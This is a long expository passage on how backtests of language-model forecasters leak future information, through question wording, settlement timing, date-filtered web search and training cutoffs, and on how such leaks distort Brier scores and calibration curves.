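Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, built the Autocast test from 6,707 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. About half had settled. The models were trained on earlier questions and tested on those that settled between mid-2021 and mid-2022. A random split could have put "Will President Biden pass the stimulus?" in the training set and "Will Trump win the 2020 election?" in the test set, and the words "President Biden"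 in the first question reveal the answer to the second.

Autocast also came with more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. For each question a search program picked out relevant articles from before the question closed or settled, and the model read them before answering. The best model got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, against 92% for the human crowd's last forecast and 50% for guessing. (These are accuracy figures for small models that are now very old, so they reveal little about calibration.)

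Current tests keep this design and tighten the dates:

- *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a fixed collection of news, cuts it off two days before a question's recorded close date, and has a second model look for articles that give the answer away.
- *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) dates each article by when a web archive collected it. The dates that the articles themselves declare run from 1995 to 2029, in a collection that ends in September 2025.
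- Li and colleagues leave a gap of six months, from January to June 2025, between the questions they count as before and after the cutoff, in case training data runs past its stated end.

All of this limits what the model can read or remember. It does nothing about clues in the questions.

### Where the questions come from

*Forecasting platforms* have the great advantage that people wrote the questions before the outcomes existed, but many of the questions are poor. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, examined 50,343 questions that Danny Halawi and colleagues had collected from five platforms for their own forecasting system. Only 21,149 had settled, and 5,516 passed the collectors' quality filter. In a random sample of 50 raw questions, Dai and colleagues found 28% well defined. The others included "Will Jamaica beat Mexico?", which has no date. Researchers often filter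 by popularity instead, but Paleka and colleagues found that this discards many reasonable questions too, especially short-lived ones that settle before they attract many forecasters.

*Market archives* hold past prices from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, so a researcher can look up what traders believed on any past date. *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) started from every Polymarket question that settled in January 2025. An archive's omissions also matter. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses Polymarket data that includes only settled contracts, so the data can't show how many similar questions were still open.

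Researchers also filter the archives, which changes what a calibration figure describes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops markets with less than $50,000 in trades and all markets in groups with one winner, such as questions about each candidate in an election. Prophet Arena, the live test described earlier, keeps such groups, and they supply most of its easy "no" answers. ECEs from these two samples aren't comparable.

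*Questions written from later news* are the third option. A language model reads an article about something that happened and writes a question that somebody could have asked beforehand. This method can produce a nearly unlimited number of questions on any topic in the news, but the article gives the model the answer before it writes the question.

### What settlement gives away

Paleka and colleagues give an example that doesn't depend on news. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so it could be included in a test run in 2025. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the only possible settled answer by 2025 was "no". A model that knows the question has been settled can therefore answer "no" with certainty, whatever it knows about her health.

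In symbols, suppose an honest forecaster in 2021 gave her a 40% chance. Then

P(yes | settled by 2025) = P(settled by 2025 | yes) × 0.4 / P(settled by 2025) = 0,

because the first factor on the right is zero. The inference can also point to "yes". Halawi and colleagues' test set, whose questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, includes "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Only a war could have settled that question so soon. Even the example on display in the Autocast paper has the flaw. It asks whether North Korea will launch a long-range missile before 1 January 2023, and it settled as "yes" in March 2022. Autocast's test period ended in mid-2022, when "no" was not yet a possible result.

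Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two published test sets. They found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET were trivial to anyone who knew they had settled. (They audited a version of PROPHET with questions settled by August 2024. The current version uses the ones from January 2025.)

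How this affects a model's score depends on whether the model picks up on it. A model that treats the pretended date as real gives its real estimate of 40% for the Queen and scores badly, which can make it look worse than it is. This is the early-settlement bias described under live tests. A model that infers that it may be in a backtest, or has learned from training on similar questions that "before 2036" usually means "yes", gets a perfect score, which can make it look better than it is.

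This is the reason for Paleka and colleagues' rule, mentioned under live tests, that a question should be used only if researchers could have verified *every possible* outcome by the time of the test. The question about the Queen can be used from 2026 and the one about Sudan from 2036. In practice, this means selecting questions by their deadline instead of the date they settled, which rules out most long-range questions.

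The rule doesn't catch every problem, though. The paper on multi-agent coordination takes each market's price from just over 24 hours before the market resolved. Suppose that moment were also the as-of date for a question about whether something will happen by 31 December. If it happened on 10 May, the as-of date would be 9 May; if it never happened, the as-of date would be 30 December. A model given a date months before the deadline could then infer that the answer is "yes", even though both outcomes were checkable by January. Choosing the as-of date without reference to the settlement date avoids this.

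### Daily Oracle: questions written from the news

Dai and colleagues use news articles for their own test, Daily Oracle. Each day the system picks six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three from the day's biggest stories. It then works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes what is new in the article and drops articles that report no new event.
2. A stronger model writes two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions. Its instructions are to make the answer to the first yes-or-no question "yes" and the answer to the second "no".
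3. The same model invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question.
4. A model scores every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unknowable before publication, and keeps those with at least 13 points out of 14.

By the end of 2024 this had produced 16,783 yes-or-no questions and 14,727 multiple-choice ones.

The filter in the last step is weak on the criterion that matters most here, which is that a question was unanswerable before the article appeared. Dai and colleagues had four people grade 60 questions on the same criteria, and their agreement on this one was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One published sample question is how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, "as reported by February 2024", which astronomers can calculate years ahead.

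A deeper problem is that news covers what happened. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. A year earlier, forecasters could have asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But hardly anyone writes articles about the revenue of a company that has closed, so a system that generates questions from articles won't produce this one.

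The questions also contain details that only hindsight could supply. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Before the event, a sensible forecaster would have put the probability near zero, and lower with each added detail. A forecaster who knows where the questions come from will instead treat the details as evidence for a yes, because nobody would name the block unless something had happened there. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this a subjective judgement.

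### How far the clues go

To measure the clues, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on some of the questions and tested it on later ones. It had no articles to read and could not have known the outcomes. Their main text reports accuracies above 80% on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. The appendix instead reports up to 80% on the four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, so it isn't clear which format the main text's figure describes. The same method reached only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

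For comparison, GPT-4 averaged 57% on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions about 2024. If the 80% figure does apply to yes-or-no questions, a far weaker model beat GPT-4 by more than 20 points, most likely because it had been trained on the dataset's patterns of phrasing. Off-the-shelf chat models seem to miss most of these clues, but a model trained on questions from the same source may pick them up. Its probabilities could then look well calibrated because of how the questions are worded rather than any ability to predict events.

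### What opposite-outcome questions repair

Daily Oracle's second yes-or-no question, whose answer has to be "no", partly prevents the choice of questions from giving away the answer. A model could otherwise do well by always answering "yes", but that strategy gets about half the questions right when the second question is included.

But the "no" questions come from the same articles, so they are about the same events with some detail changed. One asks whether the key witness in Donald Trump's New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen", which shows that the question was written from an article naming Cohen. A "no" here means that a reported event took a different form, so the questions still leave out the uneventful cases that account for most "no" answers in ordinary forecasting.

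An even split between "yes" and "no" answers is not natural either. On the platform questions that Dai and colleagues examined, 61% of the answers were "no", or 64% after filtering. In the sample of platform questions used by *The Corroboration Illusion*, 85% of the answers were "no". A model that has learned how rarely events happen will look too cautious on a set where half of them do. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards events that occurred, but defend the method for the narrower purpose of tracking how a model's accuracy changes over time, because it supplies questions in a consistent style every day.

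Open-ended questions don't force a yes-or-no answer, but they can still leak information. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 745,000 questions from news and kept 52,183 for training. Over 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks contained the answer word for word before a model rewrote them. String matching can't catch subtler leaks. One of their sample questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The wording reveals that Ukraine is about to get a new prime minister, which a forecaster in the spring would have had to predict.

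Articles can also report events late, so that the answer was public before the supposed resolution date. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was known, then checked the remaining questions by hand. These steps left 302 of the 1,000 candidate questions.

### Writing the questions first

Questions can be based on news without giving away the answers if they are written before the events. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions around the start of October 2025, each due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December. They gathered and saved web research for each question in late October. In January 2026, other models looked up the outcomes.

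Saving the research gives this design some of the convenience of a backtest. Gemini 3 Pro came out after the research stage, but Bosse and colleagues could still test it by giving it the saved research and an October date.

29% of the questions resolved "yes", close to the usual rate of about 30% on Metaculus. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, so all of them overestimated the chance of "yes" on average. The calibration term in Murphy's decomposition ranged from 0.013 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.026 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the square roots of these values give a typical gap of 11 to 16 percentage points between forecast and observed frequency. A question set written from later news could easily have hidden the bias towards "yes", because a model that overestimates how likely events are can still score well on questions about events that happened.

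Bosse and colleagues noticed one pattern that probably contributes. When a large institution announces a plan, a question about whether it will act within three months almost always resolves "no".

### Wrong labels

Recorded outcomes are sometimes wrong, though every test so far assumes they are true. Paleka and colleagues cite mistaken and disputed resolutions on Polymarket, and an error rate of 1 to 5% in an earlier study that resolved its questions by automated search. In Bosse and colleagues' project, an expert checked 100 automated resolutions and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been voided.

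Mistakes are especially likely when the right answer depends on showing that something did *not* happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The models that determined the answer got it wrong, because finding nothing in a web search is very weak evidence that no entry was added to a government database. It would be good evidence that a major war had not happened, since a war would be widely reported.

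Wrong labels distort the log score the most. Suppose an event is practically certain, but there is a 5% chance that someone records it wrongly. A forecast of 0.95 then has a better expected log score (about 0.20, where lower is better) than the more accurate forecast of 0.999 (about 0.35).

Paleka and colleagues work out a general case. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label is flipped with probability *η*. A forecaster who reports every true probability has an expected log score of ½ + *η*. One who never goes below *t* or above 1 − *t* has an expected score of

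½ + *η* − *t*(1 + 2*η*) − ln(1 − *t*),

which is lowest at *t* = 2*η* / (1 + 2*η*). With 5% errors, the best policy is to report nothing below 9% or above 91%. The gain is tiny here (0.545 against 0.550), because few questions are near the extremes. Real question sets often have many near-certain answers, as half of ForecastBench's settled market questions do, and then caution pays much more.

### How each fault bends the reliability curve

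Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 20% to one group of events and 80% to another. The table shows the frequencies that a flawed test would record for each group, assuming that each fault affects both groups equally.

| Fault in the test | Events at 20% | Events at 80% | She appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | Calibrated |
| A tenth of the questions settled early as "yes" | 28% | 82% | Too low |
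| Half of the events that didn't happen are missing | 33% | 89% | Too low |
| Half of the surprising outcomes are missing | 11% | 89% | Underconfident |
| 5% of labels flipped at random | 23% | 77% | Overconfident |
| 5% of true "yes" outcomes recorded as "no" | 19% | 76% | Too high |

A reasonable-sounding filter can remove surprising outcomes from a question set. Tao and colleagues want questions that the available news can answer, so they select questions based on an estimate of how strongly each article supports the true answer. If the news pointed firmly to one result and the other occurred, the question is likely to score badly and be dropped. But a forecaster who says 80% should be wrong a fifth of the time, and the filter tends to remove those cases.

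Balancing the answers in a question set can do similar harm. Autocast balances its yes-or-no answers by rewriting some questions as their negations. If researchers negate a random half of the questions, a consistent forecaster stays calibrated, because her 30% forecasts become 70% forecasts. Choosing which questions to negate by their outcomes can make her look miscalibrated. For example, if she gives 100 events a 30% chance and 30 happen, negating 20 of the 70 questions that resolved "no" balances the set. She now gives those 20 questions a 70% chance of "yes", but all of them resolve "yes".

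If a model overestimates the chance of "yes" and the test questions resolve "yes" unusually often, the two biases can also cancel, leaving the calibration curve on the diagonal. A good curve from a backtest is therefore only as trustworthy as the way the questions were chosen, and a bad curve may result from the test rather than the model.

### The shrinking window

A clean backtest needs questions that open after the model's training cutoff and reach their deadline before the day of the test. Staleness and horizon together therefore cannot exceed the time between the cutoff and the test. Paleka and colleagues show that this window is narrowing, because developers train on more recent data and replace their models sooner.

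Claude Opus 4.1, the model in the opening example, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 and came out in August, so the window on its release day was about five months. Stated cutoffs can be wrong by a few months, so a careful researcher might leave a two-month buffer. Every question would then have to open and close within the remaining three months. A more cautious researcher would trust only the release date, which leaves no window on release day, when people most want to know how good the model is. Alibaba's Qwen3 has no published cutoff, so Chandak and colleagues treated its release in April 2025 as the boundary and tested on events from May to August.

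Adding questions can make up for the small sample from a short window, but three months of data still can't show whether a model's year-ahead forecasts are calibrated. Waiting widens the window, but by then the model is out of date, and the next model's training data may include the answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting could become impossible if developers start updating their models continuously.

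## Audits of search: how later information reaches a dated forecast

A model's training data ends months before most of the forecasts people want from it, so forecasting systems usually let the model search the web. For example, a model trained up to March needs search to find September's inflation figures before predicting a central bank's decision in October. Searching is harmless in a live test, but in a backtest, run after the event, the same search can return the outcome.

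Most researchers rely on a date filter to keep later information out of the search results. Google's "before:" operator, for example, limits results to pages dated before a chosen day. But a backtest is sound only if everything the model reads was public by the as-of date and nothing that happened later affected which pages the search returned or how it ranked them. Ordinary search engines don't guarantee either condition.

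### How later text gets past the filter

A search engine filters pages by the date it has on record, but the model reads each page as it stands today. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a question that opened in November 2021, on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile-tracking database first published in 2017, whose editors had since added launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with nothing recent in its main text but a snippet under "related articles" that described a launch in December 2023. Paleka and colleagues point out that comments and advertisements can leak information in the same way.

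Some pages carry the wrong date. One was labelled as last updated in 2020 but included Finland's 2023 entry into NATO, which settled a question about whether the alliance would gain a member before 2024. Checking the page's stated date after the search would not have excluded it. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January through September 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October.

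A page can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that covers 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentions no war, so a reader can infer that there wasn't one.

### Ranking with hindsight

A present-day search engine's ranking can reveal information about later events even when the pages it returns are old, correctly dated and never edited. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. The first result had a wrong date, but the second was an article about how the Electoral College works, which is an odd match for a bare date unless the ranking reflects the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology.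 The top five results of a search for "Yamal" restricted to the first half of 2022 included a Barcelona fan forum's discussion of a 14-year-old footballer who later became famous.

Suppose a model in a backtest must estimate, as of 2018, how likely a pandemic is to start in Wuhan. If the first text it reads about the city is about a virology laboratory, it may raise its estimate. Checking the text for later facts won't reveal the problem, since it contains none.

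The evidence that search rankings reflect later events is only suggestive. Paleka and colleagues call this ranking bias a strong hypothesis and credit it to Gwern Branwen. In a rough control, their search for "October 7", restricted to before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned nothing about the Battle of Waterloo. But these are single searches, with no record of what the engine would have shown at the time, and they don't measure how much the ranking changes a forecast. The bias could be reduced by ranking pages with an older language model or by simple word counts, which contain no knowledge of later events. Either would probably make the search worse.

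### The audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

To find out how common leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 Metaculus questions that resolved from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google with "before:" set to the day the question opened, and through DuckDuckGo with its date range ending that day. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

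OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 to 4. It received the question, the cutoff date and the true answer, and checked the page for information that wasn't public by the cutoff. A timeline that merely omitted an event could score at most 3.

| Highest grade among a question's pages | What the later information gives away | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | On the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
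| 2 or more | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | A strong hint, or part of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of pages contained some later information (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). On Google, the share was 46% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022 and 27% for those from 2025, probably because older pages have had longer to collect updates. Backtesting on recent questions therefore reduces this leakage but still leaves a lot of it.

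Two people graded 134 of the pages by hand. The model gave the same grade 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as one grade, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. That agreement is good enough to trust the overall pattern, though perhaps not the exact percentages.

The share of questions affected also depends on how many pages a system reads. For the subset of questions used in the forecasting experiment below, an average of 2.6 out of roughly 100 pages per question gave the answer. A system that read ten pages at random would find at least one of these about a quarter of the time. Reading the top ten search results is probably riskier, since a page containing the answer is likely to rank well.

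### What the leaks did to the Brier score

El Lahib and colleagues next had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. Each question had at least one grade-4 page from Google. The model saw different selections of pages:

| Pages supplied | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
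| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The model did hardly better with clean pages than it would have by answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Its error fell by more than half with about five pages that leaked later information.

Given only pages that revealed the answer, the model came within about 12 percentage points of the outcome on half of the questions, yet its mean score was 0.129, so it must have been badly wrong on some of the others. The model or the grader may have misread a page. The prompt also included a statement that the resolution criteria hadn't yet been satisfied, which could have led the model to discount a page reporting that they had.

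This experiment doesn't show how much a typical published backtest is inflated, because it uses only questions whose answers had leaked, and the model never received the natural mixture of clean and leaky pages that a search returns. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times. El Lahib and colleagues also don't report calibration, so the effect on a reliability curve has to be worked out separately.

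### How leaked answers can repair a reliability curve

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, half resolve "yes". Without leaks, a model gives a probability of 50% on 60 questions, 80% on 20 and 20% on the other 20. It is overconfident, because only 14 of the 20 events it puts at 80% happen, and 6 of the 20 it puts at 20% do.

Suppose a leaky search reveals the answers to 20 of the questions on which the model would have said 50%, ten of them "yes" and ten "no". The pages are unclear about dates, so the model hedges, answering 80% on the "yes" questions and 20% on the "no" questions.

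| Forecast | Events that happen, without leaks | Events that happen, with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| 50% | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| 20% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| **ECE** | 0.04 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | 0.238 | 0.196 |

The forecasts now look *sharper* (more of them are far from 50%) and perfectly calibrated, but the model's own judgement hasn't changed. In live use, where no later information can leak in, events it puts at 80% will still happen 70% of the time.

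Leaks are more dangerous for a calibration study when the model only half believes them, because the model looks better calibrated only if it hedges. If it trusted the leaks and answered 99% or 1%, those 20 forecasts would fall in separate bins. The Brier score would drop further, to 0.188, but the ECE would stay at about 0.04, and the reliability curve would still show the overconfidence at 80% and 20%.

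### Layers of filters

The obvious defence is to check the text as well as the date. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting system with four layers of protection. (He is a computer scientist, not the meteorologist behind the decomposition of the Brier score.)

1. The search engine, Brave, returns only pages dated before the as-of date.
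2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each result and drops it if the text contains later information.
3. Tools that fetch data, such as share prices, stop at the as-of date.
4. The system blocks web addresses where the outcome might appear, such as the prediction market that supplied the question.

To check the second layer, Murphy had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, judge 2,272 search results from an October 2025 ForecastBench round. It flagged 341 as leaks. The filter had caught 320 of them, leaving 21 among about 1,375 retained results, or 1.5%.

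That sounds negligible, but a forecast draws on many results. The system kept about 18 per question, and at least one leak reached 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web, or 18%. This is the more relevant number for calibration, because a single page can settle a question. (Both numbers rest on one model's opinion of another's work. Grok was sometimes wrong too: in a case with a cutoff in April 2025, it flagged a page on Ethiopia because of a link whose title contained a later date.)

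The third layer also has a gap, because statistical agencies and companies revise old figures. So a data series that ends at the right date may still contain figures published later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures.

### Frozen copies of the web

If researchers save pages before the outcome is known, later edits can't affect the saved copies. Bosse and colleagues did this with the research they stored in October 2025, described in the previous section. El Lahib and colleagues describe a larger-scale version, the benchmark Bench to the Future, which sends queries to Google's live search but passes on only the results it has a stored copy of from before the question settled.

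The model then reads old text, but Google still ranks the results using later information, as the benchmark's developers acknowledge. An offline search program avoids the live engine, but it can find only pages that somebody saved. Pages saved before a question was settled may also have been saved after the forecast's as-of date. If a forecast is dated 1 March and the researchers saved the pages on 20 March, those pages can contain up to 19 days of later news.

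Frozen copies also become less useful as developers train newer models. A model trained on data from after a question was settled may reproduce the outcome from that data instead of forecasting it (discussed in the next section), so researchers need new questions and a new set of pages.

### Masking with a cutoff

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, try to keep live search while making old questions reusable. They test a model on a question only if the model's recorded training cutoff falls on or before the as-of date, which they set to the day before the question resolves. The model writes its own search queries, but the testing software attaches the date limit, so the model can't change it. A second model then reads each result and removes any that mention events after the as-of date. The second model never sees the question or the answer. A filter that knew the answer might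 remove legitimate evidence simply for pointing towards it.

The study tested 27 combinations of model and settings on 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026, then audited a random 10,000 of the search results that had passed the filter. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 137 of these, or 1.37%, as stating facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the model had not flagged.

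Zero leaks in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would add about 30 leaks to the whole sample and bring the total closer to 1.7%. That is still low, but each forecast drew on six to eight retained results in the four models for which Ma and colleagues give counts. If leaks were spread independently, 8% to 11% of forecasts would include at least one.

The audit also can't detect an answer that became public before the recorded resolution date. One question asked for the top three in the Monaco Grand Prix, with a recorded resolution date of 8 June 2026. The filter correctly kept a race report from 7 June, the last permitted day. GPT-5.3 Codex at its low reasoning setting found the report and got full marks in all three attempts. At the default setting it didn't search, and scored zero each time.

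In a separate comparison, four models answered the same 300 questions without search, with date-limited search, and with date-limited search plus the content filter. Both search conditions used the same stored results.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
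| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Scores are out of 100, and random guessing gets about 34. Removing the content filter added 12.7 to 16.4 points. The best and worst of the 27 main configurations were 11 points apart, so the filter affected scores more than the choice of model did.

Filtered search still helped, by 11 to 19 points, whereas clean pages gave no benefit in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment. The timing of the searches probably explains much of the difference. A forecaster can find a lot of legitimate evidence the day before a question resolves but may find very little on the day it opens.

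The models in OracleProto choose answers without stating probabilities, so the table shows how much later information can improve accuracy but doesn't measure its effect on calibration.

### What a filter takes away

Ma and colleagues warn against treating the whole 13 to 16 points as leakage, because their filter kept only 40 to 43% of the search results and some of what it removed was legitimate. Its instructions are to drop any result that mentions a scheduled event after the as-of date, or speculation about one, and to drop a result when in doubt. The filter can therefore remove a page that says a central bank meets in October, even though a forecaster in September may well know this. It also makes plain mistakes, and in one case it classified a page from September 2025 as later than a cutoff in April 2026.

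Murphy's filter dropped 577 of the results that the second model labeled clean, or 30% of them. In a separate case with a March 2025 cutoff, the filter misclassified a page about typical June weather in Dijon as a report on June 2025.

Paleka and colleagues describe a case where removing evidence makes a forecaster look better than it is, although losing evidence should normally make it look worse. Suppose an article said in May that a merger would almost certainly go through, the merger collapsed in June, and the newspaper updated the article. A filter removes the page because of the update. A real forecaster in May would have read the original and been misled, but the backtested model is not given the article and so avoids a mistake it would have made.

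Filtering search results can also distort measured calibration. For example, a model might read optimistic coverage of 100 mergers and give each a 90% chance of going through, when only 80 do. If a filter removes half of the coverage, the model may become less sure and give each an 80% chance. It would then look perfectly calibrated in the backtest, but in live use, with all the coverage available, it would be overconfident by ten points.

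Recovering the earlier version of a page is better than discarding the page. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so Murphy's system can fetch the one that was current on the as-of date. For the rest of the web, researchers would have to rely on archives such as the Wayback Machine, which store copies of pages from particular days. El Lahib and colleagues suggest testing this approach against frozen collections but haven't done so.

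## Leakage through the model's own knowledge: theory and planted-leak experiments

A model with no search tool can still leak later information into a backtest, because its training text may include reports of the outcome. Researchers usually avoid this by testing only on events after the training cutoff, which works as long as the cutoff date is accurate.

### How firm is a stated cutoff?

Facts from after a model's stated cutoff can reach it through tuning data collected later, such as people's preferences between answers, or through its standing instructions (the *system prompt*). For example, Paleka and colleagues report that one model had a November 2024 cutoff, but its system prompt on Anthropic's website included Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025.

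A model's answers are not a reliable guide to what its training data covers. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation, and responds that it has no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added a line to the system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two met on 15 November in San Francisco. The meeting was not public until 8 November, after the documented cutoff.

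That looks like knowledge from after the cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm it. The press was already discussing a visit in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely day. Either way, a denial like the model's first answer is poor evidence that a model doesn't know about an event.

The two safeguards already mentioned, a buffer of a few months and the release date, both reduce the number of usable questions. The release date is safer, since most developers don't change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) after release. But for this version of GPT-4o, using only events after the release date excludes about nine months of events, most of which the model had probably never seen. Newer models are often released within a few months of their stated cutoff, so a buffer of that length extends to the release date.

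### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Another common check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, the researcher concludes that it remembers outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the model's background knowledge also goes stale. A model trained up to December has fresher knowledge for forecasting January than for forecasting the following autumn, so its scores would get worse over time even if it had never read about any outcome.

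Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with 1,646 settled market questions from ForecastBench's public archive. They had five models answer without search and kept, for each model, only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff. To adjust for question difficulty, they scored each forecast by how much its squared error improved on the crowd's. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the two halves, as an auditor would compare scores before and after a cutoff.

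GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the check would have flagged four of the five models for remembering outcomes that their training data shouldn't contain. MiniMax-M3 had a gap of only 0.017, but its questions also covered the shortest period because its cutoff was the latest. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same period, March to July 2026, none of the gaps was significant, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

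This last result only weakly supports the documented cutoffs, although Zhang and Stadie also cite it as evidence for them. GPT-5 was already answering ForecastBench questions in August 2025, so it could not have read about events in March 2026, whatever its true cutoff. If its tuning data ran a few months past the stated date, testing on a later period would remove both the resulting leakage and the advantage of fresher knowledge. The claim that these models can't have memorized the answers therefore depends on the stated cutoffs being accurate to within about a month.

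The general argument doesn't depend on these five models. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Call the score it would have earned without any leaked information its *honest* score. Before the cutoff,

observed score = honest score − saving from leakage,

and the test reveals only the left-hand side. The honest score could be 0.15 with no leakage, 0.20 with a saving of 0.05, or 0.25 with a saving of 0.10 if the older questions were harder for the model. Since a Brier score can't exceed 1, the saving could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. More questions would pin down the 0.15 more precisely without narrowing that range. Equal scores before and after don't prove that a test is clean either, because leakage may be making up for worse honest forecasts on the older questions.

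(The upper end of the range is absurd, since it would require honest forecasts that were certain and always wrong. Someone willing to assume that the model does no worse than always answering 50% can cut the range to between 0 and 0.10. But that is an assumption from outside the scores, and an overconfident model can break it.)

### How much a partial memory saves

A model need not remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull on the forecast. Let *h* be the honest forecast, *o* the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for full memorization. The model's forecast is then

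*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wo*.

Subtracting *o* from both sides gives *p* − *o* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *o*), so the pull shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − *w*. Squaring gives a Brier score of (1 − *w*)²*b*, where *b* = (*h* − *o*)² is the honest score. The saving is

*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b*(2*w* − *w*²).

Take an event that happens, for which the honest forecast is 0.3:

| Pull, *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full saving |
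|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Pulling the forecast halfway toward the outcome moves it to 0.65. That forecast hardly suggests that the model has seen the answer, yet it captures three quarters of the gain from full memorization. The gain also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. If it would have been 0.9, the gain from a pull of one half would have been only 0.0075, compared with 0.3675 here. Leaked answers to easy questions therefore barely matter, so Zhang and Stadie think it is misleading to report an average rate of contamination.

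The formula leaves out information that pulls a forecast the wrong way, such as a mistaken news report.

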